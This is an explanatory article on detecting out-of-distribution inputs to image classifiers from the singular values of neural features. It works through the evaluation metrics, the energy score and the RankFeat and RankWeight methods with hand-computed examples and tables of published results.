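# Out-of-distribution detection from the singular values of neural features: RankFeat, SpecGap and tracking spectra over time

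## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what do singular values measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from a machine-learning model's training distribution. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier with ten classes still picks one of the ten when it is given a photograph of something else, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs beside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

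Many detectors are post hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without changing its weights. Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, and several groups since have looked for signs of an OOD input in the spectrum of a matrix, which is the ordered list of its singular values or eigenvalues.

### Scores, thresholds and decisions

Whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's labels. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for that classifier, but a blurry photograph of a dog is not, because "dog" is one of the ten labels and the classifier should still classify it correctly. Formally, they require the OOD distribution to put nearly all of its probability in regions where the ID distribution has almost none.

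Some OOD images are much harder to detect than others, so benchmarks split them into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other small object photographs as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, and they found no clear way to separate near from far by meaning, so they used "near" for the test sets on which detectors did worse.

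Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradPCA* that no detector is optimal against every possible OOD distribution, which makes the task ill-posed as people usually state it. They narrow the question to whether an input lies where the ID distribution has any probability. Published results hold only for the OOD sets that researchers chose to test.

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, with higher values for inputs that look ID, and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Practitioners usually choose $\gamma$ so that about 95% of ID inputs pass. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs the detector will encounter.

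### FPR95 and AUROC, by counting

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. For example, if 20 ID inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, a threshold that accepts scores of 2 or more accepts 19 of them, or 95%. If five OOD inputs have scores 0.5, 0.7, 1.5, 3.5 and 6.5, the same threshold accepts two of them, so FPR95 is 40%.

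AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that it measures how likely an ID input is to score higher than an OOD input. The example has 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, which form 100 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.7 score below all 20 ID inputs, the one at 1.5 scores below 19, the one at 3.5 below 17 and the one at 6.5 below 14. The ID input therefore scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 90%.

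Either FPR95 or AUROC alone can miss a lot about a detector's performance. If the scores of the two accepted OOD inputs rise from 3.5 and 6.5 to 18.5 and 19.5, FPR95 stays at 40% because the same two inputs are still accepted, but AUROC falls to 62%.

Random scores give an AUROC of 50% but an FPR95 of about 95%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, because the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs then accepts about 95% of OOD inputs too. An FPR95 of 70% is therefore poor, but clearly better than chance.

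Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the original example, catching 95% of the five OOD inputs means catching all five, so the threshold must be above 6.5. It then rejects six of the 20 ID inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 30% instead of the 40% under the other convention. The AUROC is the same either way. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, so their FPR95 figures are not directly comparable with those from papers that treat ID as positive.

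### The energy score and its weak point

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The standard baseline detector scores an input by its largest softmax probability. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score from the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_Q(x)$ themselves:

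$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \exp f_k(x).$$

Strictly, this score is the negative of what Liu and colleagues call the energy (at a temperature of one); they flip the sign so that ID inputs score higher. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by exactly 5 but leaves every softmax probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues show an ID image from CIFAR-10 and an OOD image from a set of house numbers, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. The energy scores of the two images are 11.19 and 7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate them. Over six OOD sets, with a CIFAR-10 network, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%.

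The weak point is in the formula. The sum of exponentials is at least as big as its largest term and at most $Q$ times that term, so

$$\max_k f_k(x) < S(x) \le \max_k f_k(x) + \log Q.$$

With 1,000 classes, $\log Q$ is about 6.9. If one logit is 20 and the other 999 are zero, the energy score is 20.000002. A single inflated logit is therefore enough to put an OOD input over the threshold, whatever the values of the other 999.

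Inflated logits are common. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) give high-confidence predictions almost everywhere far from their training data. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. In the layer just before the logits, the average activation on ID images was nearly the same across units. On OOD images it varied widely, with sharp peaks in a few units that can inflate the logits. The energy score's FPR95 on that network averaged 58.41% over four OOD sets, which was better than softmax's 66.95% but meant that it still accepted more than half of the OOD images on average.

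The energy score does not always beat the softmax baseline. *In or Out?* (2023) compared scores on many ImageNet networks using NINCO, a hand-checked set of 64 OOD classes. On 11 of the 12 networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, the energy score accepted more OOD inputs than the softmax baseline did. For one of these, ConvNeXt-B, the mean acceptance rate was 64.7% with softmax and 89.1% with energy. When the same architecture was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, energy did better, with a rate of 43.3% compared with 47.2% for softmax. The energy score's performance therefore depends heavily on the network, which matters for any method that alters a network's features and then computes an energy score from the result.

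### From one image to a matrix, and from the matrix to logits

A convolutional layer slides a set of learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers $H$ high and $W$ wide that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. A layer with $C$ filters outputs $C$ such grids for each image. Flattening each grid into a row of length $HW$ and stacking the rows gives the $C \times HW$ feature matrix $X$, with one row per channel and one column per position. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so $X$ is 2,048 × 49.

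Most convolutional classifiers finish in two steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel by its average over all positions. Song and colleagues write this as a product $Xm$, where $m$ is a column of $HW$ entries all equal to $1/HW$. A linear head, with a weight matrix $W$ (not to be confused with the grid width) and a bias vector $b$, then turns the $C$ averages into $Q$ logits:

$$y = WXm + b.$$

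After the last convolutional block, everything up to the logits is linear, apart from a constant $b$. If $X$ is a sum of several matrices, the logits are the sum of their contributions, plus $b$. This makes it interesting to split $X$ into parts.

### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of very simple ones:

$$X = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + \cdots$$

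For a feature matrix, each $u_i$ is a pattern over channels and each $v_i$ is a pattern over positions. All are unit vectors, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_i$. The product $u_i v_i^T$ is a rank-1 matrix, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. The singular value $s_i \ge 0$ is the strength of that part, and by convention $s_1$ is the largest. The number of parts is at most the length of the matrix's shorter side, which is 49 in the ResNet-50 example.

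A 2 × 2 case can be done by hand. Let

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $X$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, the same direction stretched by 4. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$, a stretch by 2. The singular values are therefore 4 and 2. (Reading them off as plain stretches works because this matrix is symmetric and both stretches are positive; in general $u_i$ and $v_i$ differ.) Scaled to length one, the first direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the decomposition is

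$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix of 2s is the dominant component, $s_1 u_1 v_1^T$. The squared entries of $X$ add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, $4^2 + 2^2$. The dominant component accounts for 16 of the 20, or 80% of the squared magnitude.

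Suppose this $X$ came from a layer with two channels and two positions. In the dominant component, both channels have the same value at both positions. In the remainder, one channel is stronger on the left and the other is stronger on the right. Average pooling gives $(2, 2)$ for $X$, $(2, 2)$ for the dominant component and $(0, 0)$ for the remainder. The remainder therefore has no effect on the logits, although it accounts for a fifth of the squared magnitude of $X$.

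The general formula has the same lesson in it. Putting the SVD into the expression for the logits gives

$$y = b + \sum_i s_i \,(v_i^T m)\, W u_i.$$

A part moves the logits a lot only if its singular value is large, its pattern over positions does not average to nearly zero, and the head has sizeable weights along its channel pattern. Singular values do not depend on spatial layout, so shuffling the 49 positions leaves them unchanged.

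### What pure noise looks like

Whether a singular value is "large" depends on what a matrix of pure noise would produce. Random matrix theory describes this, usually in terms of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. For a $d \times N$ matrix $X$, the sample covariance $\frac{1}{N}XX^T$ has eigenvalues $s_i^2/N$, which are 8 and 2 in the 2 × 2 example.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes these eigenvalues when the entries of $X$ are independent, with mean zero and a common variance $\sigma^2$. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, state it with the aspect ratio $q = d/N$. As both sides of the matrix grow with $q$ fixed, the eigenvalues settle into the density

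$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 q \lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2 (1 \pm \sqrt{q})^2,$$

between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. (This form is for $q \le 1$; with more rows than samples, some eigenvalues are exactly zero.) With unit variance and $q = 0.25$, the edges are $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and $(1 + 0.5)^2 = 2.25$. The true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the sample shows some directions with nine times the variance of others, purely because the number of samples is limited. An eigenvalue of 2 is no evidence of anything here. An eigenvalue of 5 would be. Readers who check the law in *RankFeat* should know that Song and colleagues print the ratio upside down for their own scaling, which would put these edges at 1 and 9.

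The mean-zero assumption matters because feature matrices taken after a ReLU have no negative entries, so their mean is above zero unless every entry is zero. For example, a 2,048 × 49 matrix of independent random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a largest singular value of about 320. Subtracting the mean reduces it to about 52. Almost all of the original matrix's dominant component therefore comes from the average level of the entries, not from any relationship between particular channels and positions. Ettori and colleagues argue that in language models, the normalisation inside each layer keeps activations roughly centred and only weakly correlated. That is a reason to try the law as a baseline, but it falls short of the independence the theorem requires.

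### Five different matrices

In papers on spectral detection, "the spectrum" can refer to any of at least five different spectra, and a large leading value means something different in each.

RankFeat uses a separate feature matrix for each image. A large $s_1$ in this matrix means that one pattern over channels recurs across positions, or that activations are high overall. Ettori and colleagues build their matrix from a window of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. They join the activations of several layers into one vector per token and stack the most recent $N$ vectors, so a single response yields a sequence of spectra. *SpectralGap* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) takes eigenvalues from the Laplacian of an input graph, a matrix that records which nodes have edges between them and contains no network activations.

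The covariance of a dataset is different because it is computed from many training inputs and then stays fixed. Principal component analysis finds the leading eigenvectors of this covariance, which are the directions along which the data vary most. Seleznova and colleagues apply it to gradients, which measure how sensitive a network's output is to its parameters. Such a method compares a new input's vector with directions already computed from the training data, and doesn't compute a spectrum for the input itself.

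Finally, a network's weight matrices are fixed after training, so their singular values are the same for every input. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) uses SVD to extract the leading rank-1 components of a network's weights.

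## How do RankFeat and RankWeight score an input?

RankFeat and RankWeight each delete the dominant rank-1 component of a matrix inside a trained classifier, then compute the energy score from the resulting logits. RankFeat does this to each image's feature matrix, while RankWeight does it once to a weight matrix, for all images. Song, Wang and Sebe added RankWeight in *RankFeat&RankWeight* (2023), an extended version of their 2022 paper.

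### The observation behind RankFeat

Song and colleagues compared the five largest singular values of feature matrices from ImageNet-1K, their ID data, with those from four OOD datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures. On all four, the largest singular value tended to be higher than on ImageNet, while the other values were about the same.

Song and colleagues computed the share of a feature matrix's squared magnitude that lies in its dominant component, $s_1^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$. The share averaged 28.57% for ImageNet, 35.17% for Places, 35.79% for SUN, 38.74% for iNaturalist and 42.21% for Textures. These differences are moderate. If the other singular values were the same everywhere, the averages would correspond to an $s_1$ about 16% larger for Places than for ImageNet, and about 35% larger for Textures than for ImageNet.

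Song and colleagues then deleted the dominant component and had the network classify what was left. Most ID images kept their predicted class, while most OOD images changed theirs. On iNaturalist, most softmax confidences were then below 0.1. They concluded that the dominant component may be largely responsible for overconfident predictions on OOD images.

RankFeat uses only the energy score after the removal and doesn't check whether the prediction changes.

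### From an image to a RankFeat score

A ResNet groups its convolutional layers into four blocks, and the output of Block 4 is the last feature map before pooling. Applied to Block 4, RankFeat has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network to the end of Block 4 and flatten the output into the $C \times HW$ feature matrix $X$.
2. Find the largest singular value $s_1$ and its singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$.
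3. Subtract the dominant component: $X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^T$.
4. Fold $X'$ back into $C$ grids of $H \times W$ numbers and run the rest of the network on it, which gives new logits $y'$.
5. Compute the score $\log \sum_k \exp(y'_k)$ and accept the image if it exceeds the threshold.

In their main experiments, Song and colleagues resized images to 480 × 480 pixels and used a ResNetv2-101. Block 4 then outputs 2,048 channels on a 15 × 15 grid, so $X$ is 2,048 × 225 and has up to 225 components, of which RankFeat removes one. The method decomposes each image's matrix separately, so an image's score doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

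RankFeat has no parameters to fit, so it needs ID images only to choose the acceptance threshold, as any detector does. ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, also needs them to set the cap. The user still has to choose which block to apply RankFeat to.

If everything after Block 4 is linear, removing the dominant component deletes the $i = 1$ term from the earlier formula for the logits. This holds for a network that goes straight from its last block to average pooling. The network that Song and colleagues used most, a ResNetv2, has a normalisation step and a ReLU in between, so the formula is only approximate for it.

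Because the removal also changes some ID predictions, a system should take its class label from the original logits and use the modified ones only for detection. With Block 4, this adds little computation because only the last few operations have to run twice.

RankFeat also works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a vector, or token, for each. The tokens at a layer form a matrix, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of this matrix at a layer near the end of the network. On one transformer, Swin-B, the energy score performed poorly even without the removal, so Song and colleagues kept the removal but used the softmax score on the modified logits instead.

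The direction of the scores is worth checking in any ready-made implementation. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rankfeat*, which carries an "AI coded" badge, the documentation describes both the inner scoring function and the final result as outlier scores. But the code returns the inner function's value with its sign reversed, so the two descriptions cannot both be right. Scoring a few known ID and OOD images would show whether higher final scores indicate OOD inputs.

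### A worked example with three channels

Suppose a layer has three channels and three positions. Pooling adds up each channel and divides by three. The head has no bias and two classes: the logit for class A is the sum of pooled channels 1 and 2, and the logit for class B is pooled channel 3. Let the feature matrices of an ID and an OOD input be

$$X_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_{\text{OOD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

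The singular values of a diagonal matrix with no negative entries are its diagonal entries. The dominant component is therefore a matrix that keeps the 3 in the top left corner of the ID matrix, or the 6 in the OOD matrix, and has zeros everywhere else. RankFeat replaces that entry with zero.

| Input | Pooled channels | Logit A | Logit B | Energy score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, before removal | 1.00, 0.83, 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 2.03 | A |
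| ID, after removal | 0, 0.83, 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.31 | A |
| OOD, before removal | 2.00, 0.17, 0.33 | 2.17 | 0.33 | 2.31 | A |
| OOD, after removal | 0, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.95 | B |

Before the removal, the OOD input has the higher score, so any threshold that accepts the ID input also accepts the OOD input. After the removal, the ID input has the higher score, and a threshold of 1.1 would separate them. The ID prediction stays at A because channel 2 also supports A. The OOD input had almost no support for A outside channel 1, so its prediction changes to B.

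The 6 does not affect the final score. If it were 60, the OOD input would still score 0.95 after the removal. The OOD input scores lower than the ID input because its remainder is weaker, with 0.5 in channel 2 where the ID input has 2.5. If it also had 2.5 there, both inputs would score 1.31 and RankFeat could not separate them, even though one has twice the $s_1$ of the other. However, Song and colleagues found the remaining singular values to be about the same for ID and OOD images. If so, any separation has to come from the patterns that go with those values, specifically from how those patterns average over positions and how the head weighs them.

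Pooling can also reduce the remainder to zero, as in the earlier 2 × 2 example, and the logits then equal the biases. This happens in a matrix of any size if $v_1$ is constant over all positions, because the other $v_i$ are perpendicular to it and so their entries sum to zero. In a purely linear head, RankFeat can therefore give an informative score only when the dominant pattern varies across the image.

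### Averaging the logits of two blocks

RankFeat can also remove the dominant component after Block 3. The modified features then pass through the layers of Block 4, so their effect on the logits is no longer a simple sum. For 480 × 480 images, the Block 3 matrix of a ResNetv2-101 is 1,024 × 900.

Song and colleagues reasoned that the two blocks may carry different information about an image, and combined them. If $y'$ are the logits after removal at Block 3 and $y''$ those after removal at Block 4, the combined score is

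$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \exp\left(\frac{y'_k + y''_k}{2}\right).$$

The Python library detectors implements this version. It removes the dominant component from the Block 4 features and computes one set of logits. Then it starts again from the original image, removes the dominant component from the Block 3 features, runs Block 4 on the result and computes a second set. The second run removes nothing from the output of Block 4, so each set of logits reflects a single removal. The code computes Blocks 1 to 3 twice for each image, which it could avoid by storing the Block 3 features.

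Averaging the logits, rather than the two scores, lowers an image's score when the two sets of logits favour different classes. Suppose there are two classes, and one set of logits is (4, 0) while the other is (0, 4). Each set has an energy score of 4.02, so the average score is also 4.02. The averaged logits are (2, 2), which give a score of only 2.69. If both sets were (4, 0), the combined score would remain 4.02. Lowering the score in this way would help detection if such disagreement is more common on OOD images. That seems plausible given how often the removal changes their predictions, though Song and colleagues do not make this argument. They chose to average the logits because this did better in most comparisons than the other fusion rules they tried.

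### Finding the dominant component by power iteration

A full SVD of a 2,048 × 225 matrix computes 225 components, but RankFeat uses only the dominant one. According to the MMiDS Textbook's *Power iteration*, no exact method exists for computing SVDs in general, so practical methods approach the solution step by step. Power iteration is a simple method of this kind that can find the dominant component without computing the others.

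It starts with a random vector $v$ that has one entry per position, and repeats two updates:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Xv}{\lVert Xv \rVert}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{X^T u}{\lVert X^T u \rVert}.$$

Since $X$ is $C \times HW$, the product $Xv$ has one entry per channel and $X^T u$ has one entry per position. After enough rounds, $u$ and $v$ are close to $u_1$ and $v_1$, and $s_1 = u^T X v$. Both vectors may have their signs reversed, but the signs cancel in $u_1 v_1^T$.

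Song and colleagues swap $u$ and $v$ in the printed update, multiplying $X$ by $u$ to obtain $v$. This works if $u$ has one entry per position, but in their removal formula $u_1$ has one entry per channel. Code that followed both formulas literally would subtract an $HW \times C$ matrix from a $C \times HW$ one.

To see why the method works, write the starting vector as a mixture of all the position patterns, $v = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \cdots$. One round multiplies $v$ by $X^T X$ (apart from the scaling to length one), which multiplies each $c_i$ by $s_i^2$. After $k$ rounds, the size of the second pattern relative to the first is

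$$\left|\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right| \left(\frac{s_2}{s_1}\right)^{2k}.$$

The larger the ratio $s_1/s_2$, the faster the second pattern shrinks relative to the first. Suppose the three-channel example starts with equal amounts of each pattern. For the ID matrix, with $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 2.5$, the second pattern is still 69% as large as the first after one round, and it takes 13 rounds to fall below 1%. For the OOD matrix, with $s_1 = 6$ and $s_2 = 1$, it falls to 2.8% after one round and below 0.1% after two. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal, the method never settles on one of the two patterns, but then the matrix has no single dominant component to find.

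Stopping early therefore affects ID and OOD images differently. If OOD images have a larger $s_1$ and a similar $s_2$, the estimate of their dominant component is nearly exact after a few rounds, while the estimate for many ID images still mixes several patterns. In practice, Song and colleagues found that 20 rounds gave almost the same detection results as a full SVD.

### RankWeight: the same removal, applied to the weights

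RankWeight carries the idea over to the layer that produces the features. Let $M$ be the weight matrix of the last layer before the classification head. In a convolutional network this is the last convolution, and in a transformer it is the last linear layer of the final block. Song and colleagues compute its largest singular value $\tilde{s}_1$ with the vectors $\tilde{u}_1$ and $\tilde{v}_1$, and replace $M$ with

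$$M' = M - \tilde{s}_1 \tilde{u}_1 \tilde{v}_1^T.$$

The score is the energy score of the modified network's logits. After that one SVD, scoring each image takes only an ordinary pass through the network.

Suppose the layer receives features $Z$ and outputs $MZ$. With the modified weights it outputs

$$M'Z = MZ - \tilde{s}_1 \tilde{u}_1 (\tilde{v}_1^T Z).$$

At each position, RankWeight removes the output's part along the fixed channel pattern $\tilde{u}_1$, and the amount removed depends on how closely the incoming features match $\tilde{v}_1$. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and copies its second has singular values 2 and 1. RankWeight deletes the component with singular value 2, so incoming features (3, 1) produce (0, 1) instead of (6, 1). Incoming features (0, 4) produce (0, 4) with or without the deletion. RankWeight can therefore leave an image's features unchanged,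 whereas RankFeat always removes their largest component.

These equations leave out a ResNet's skip connections, which add earlier features to the output of each block's last convolution. RankWeight doesn't alter these connections, so the final feature matrix can still contain the pattern $\tilde{u}_1$.

RankWeight changes only the network's weights, so it combines easily with other post hoc detectors, including ReAct. To combine it with RankFeat, one replaces the weights and then removes the dominant component from each feature matrix the modified network produces.

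It is unclear from the published description of RankWeight how the convolution weights are turned into the matrix that SVD needs. A convolutional layer stores its weights in an array with four dimensions (output channels, input channels, kernel height and kernel width). The short code listing from Song and colleagues passes the weights of Block 4's last convolution to PyTorch's SVD function without reshaping them. The next line uses a multiplication that accepts only three-dimensional arrays, so the listing would stop with an error if run as printed.

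The last convolution in a ResNetv2-101 has a 1 × 1 kernel, so the obvious way to decompose its weights is to drop the two dimensions of size one and use the remaining 2,048 × 512 matrix. This fits the equations, in which $M$ is a single matrix. For a layer with a 3 × 3 kernel, one would have to choose between flattening the kernel and writing out the whole convolution as one large matrix, which give different singular values.

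The listing's indexing, however, looks the same as in RankFeat's code, where the first dimension indexes the images in a batch. Reusing RankFeat's reshaping as well would produce 2,048 separate 512 × 1 matrices, one for each output channel. Each matrix would have only one component because it has a single column. Removing that component would set every weight in the layer to zero, and only the skip connection would still carry information to the head. This line is worth checking first when reproducing the RankWeight results.

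## What did the authors of RankFeat and RankWeight find?

In 2022, Song and colleagues reported that RankFeat accepted 36.80% of OOD images on average in their main ImageNet experiment, compared with 54.70% for the best earlier method. In 2023, they reported that adding RankWeight reduced the average to 16.13%. The gains vary widely between test sets and networks. The comparisons that informed the design also used the same OOD images as the main results.

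### The main experiment

The classifier was a ResNetv2-101 from Google's BiT-S models, trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from versions of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures that other researchers had prepared to have no categories in common with ImageNet. Song and colleagues treated ID inputs as the positive class when they computed FPR95.

They compared RankFeat with six post hoc detectors: the softmax baseline, the energy score, ReAct, ODIN, Mahalanobis and GradNorm. ODIN divides the logits by a constant (here 1,000) before applying softmax. Mahalanobis measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. GradNorm measures how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, then uses the size of that distance's gradient at the last layer as its score.

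The table combines the results from 2022 with the two RankWeight rows that Song and colleagues added in 2023. All values are percentages, and all columns except the last give FPR95.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.69 | 79.89 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
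| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.71 |
| ReAct | 44.52 | 52.71 | 62.66 | 70.73 | 57.66 | 86.67 |
| RankFeat, Block 4 | 46.54 | 27.88 | 38.26 | 46.06 | 39.69 | 87.84 |
| RankFeat, Block 3 | 49.61 | 39.91 | 51.82 | 41.84 | 45.80 | 90.80 |
| RankFeat, both blocks | 41.31 | 29.27 | 39.34 | 37.29 | 36.80 | 92.15 |
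| RankWeight | 45.96 | 45.51 | 52.12 | 68.28 | 52.95 | 88.24 |
| RankFeat and RankWeight | 12.97 | 10.64 | 15.64 | 25.27 | 16.13 | 96.20 |

The abstracts of both papers report a 17.90% reduction in average FPR95, which is the difference in percentage points between GradNorm and the two-block version of RankFeat. In relative terms, this version accepted about a third fewer OOD images than GradNorm, but it still accepted more than one in three.

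RankFeat also did slightly better than MOS, a method that requires extra training. MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97%, almost the same as RankFeat on Block 4 alone.

RankWeight alone was only 1.75 points better than GradNorm. Compared with the plain energy score, RankWeight lowered the average FPR95 by 18 points, two-block RankFeat by 34, and the two together by 55. The size of the combined gain is more surprising, and it suggests that the two methods don't delete mostly the same information.

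### Uneven gains across the four test sets

On Places, the share of OOD images that two-block RankFeat accepted was 21.52 percentage points lower than for GradNorm, the best earlier method there. On iNaturalist, it was only 3.21 points lower than for ReAct, and the two methods' AUROCs were nearly identical, at 91.91% and 91.81%.

Block 4 alone had a lower AUROC on iNaturalist (81.49%) than the softmax baseline (87.59%) and every other earlier method except Mahalanobis. But its FPR95 of 46.54% was far better than softmax's 63.69%.

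These results are compatible if the accepted OOD images score very high. At an AUROC of 81.49%, the OOD image outscores the ID image in 18.51% of pairs. The 53.46% of OOD images below the threshold each outscore at most 5% of ID images, so they account for at most 2.67 of those 18.51 points. The accepted OOD images account for the rest, so they outscore at least 34% of ID images on average. For the plain energy score, the same calculation gives at most 18%.

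Block 4 RankFeat therefore accepted fewer iNaturalist images than the energy score did, but gave high scores to many of those it accepted. Raising the threshold to reject more of them would also reject many ID images.

### Removing more components, or keeping only the first

Song and colleagues ran several ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. In one set, they varied which components of the Block 4 feature matrix they passed to the rest of the network.

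| Components used | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (energy score) | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| All but the first (RankFeat) | 46.54 | 27.88 | 38.26 | 46.06 | 39.69 | 87.84 |
| All but the first two | 50.04 | 48.55 | 56.23 | 76.86 | 57.92 | 87.51 |
| All but the first three | 55.19 | 48.97 | 56.63 | 86.95 | 61.94 | 86.17 |
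| Only the first | 48.97 | 62.63 | 72.42 | 49.42 | 58.49 | 86.30 |

Removing a second component raised the average FPR95 by 18 points. Song and colleagues think this fits their earlier observation that only the largest singular value differs much between ID and OOD images. On Textures, removing three components was worse than removing none.

The AUROC results support removing just one component much less clearly. Removing a second component lowered the average AUROC by only 0.33 points and raised it on iNaturalist from 81.49% to 89.30%. The best number of components to remove therefore depends on the metric and the OOD set.

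Keeping only the dominant component gave an average AUROC of 86.30% (last row of the table), higher than the energy score's 82.74% on the full matrix. The improvement came from iNaturalist and Textures, while results on the two scene datasets were close to those of the plain energy score. The high average is harder to fit with the idea that the dominant component causes overconfidence on OOD images. If the component simply gave OOD images higher scores than ID images, the AUROC should be below 50%. The component evidently also contains information that helps to recognise ID images.

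### Depth, training and speed

RankFeat works only in the later part of the network. Its average FPR95 was 76.65% when applied after Block 1 and 73.23% after Block 2, both worse than the plain energy score. On Textures, applying it after Block 1 gave 94.15%, about what random scores would give. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results in early blocks to early features containing less information about the meaning of an image.

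Song and colleagues also checked whether the difference in singular values comes from the images alone. In a ResNetv2 with random weights, the largest singular values were similar for ID and OOD images, and the gap grew as training progressed. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that OOD images just have more repetitive pixels, since that should have produced a gap in the untrained network too.

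The speed comparison used batches of 16 images on a single graphics card. With a full SVD, RankFeat took 18.01 ms per image and had an average FPR95 of 39.69%. With 20 rounds of power iteration, it took 9.22 ms and had an FPR95 of 39.75%. ReAct took 8.79 ms, most of which must be spent running the network, because capping activations takes very little compute. On that estimate, RankFeat's removal step takes roughly 0.4 ms with power iteration, instead of 9 ms with a full SVD.

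Using fewer rounds of power iteration saves almost no time. Five rounds took 9.00 ms and raised the average FPR95 to 41.36%. FPR95 rose on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but fell slightly on Textures. Textures has the largest average share of squared magnitude in the dominant component, so power iteration may converge fastest on its images.

### A small network and three transformers

In the 2022 paper, Song and colleagues also tested SqueezeNet, a small network for mobile devices, and the vision transformer T2T-ViT-24. They added two more transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, in 2023. The table gives average FPR95 over the same four OOD sets. The SqueezeNet results for RankFeat use its two-block version.

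| Network | Energy | Best earlier method | RankFeat | RankWeight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 67.65 | 66.16 (GradNorm) | 54.14 | 60.51 | 45.29 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 61.70 | 57.59 (ODIN) | 51.58 | 47.92 | 37.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.26 | 61.91 (ODIN) | 60.75 | 72.69 | 50.95 |
| Swin-B | 85.58 | 68.05 (softmax) | 62.21 | 64.54 | 52.32 |

RankFeat had a lower average false positive rate than the earlier methods on every network, but its lead was only 1.16 points on ViT-B/16. It accepted 62.90% of iNaturalist images on that network, compared with 47.96% for the softmax baseline. Combining RankFeat and RankWeight gave the lowest average on each network, but these averages were all far above the 16.13% on the ResNetv2-101.

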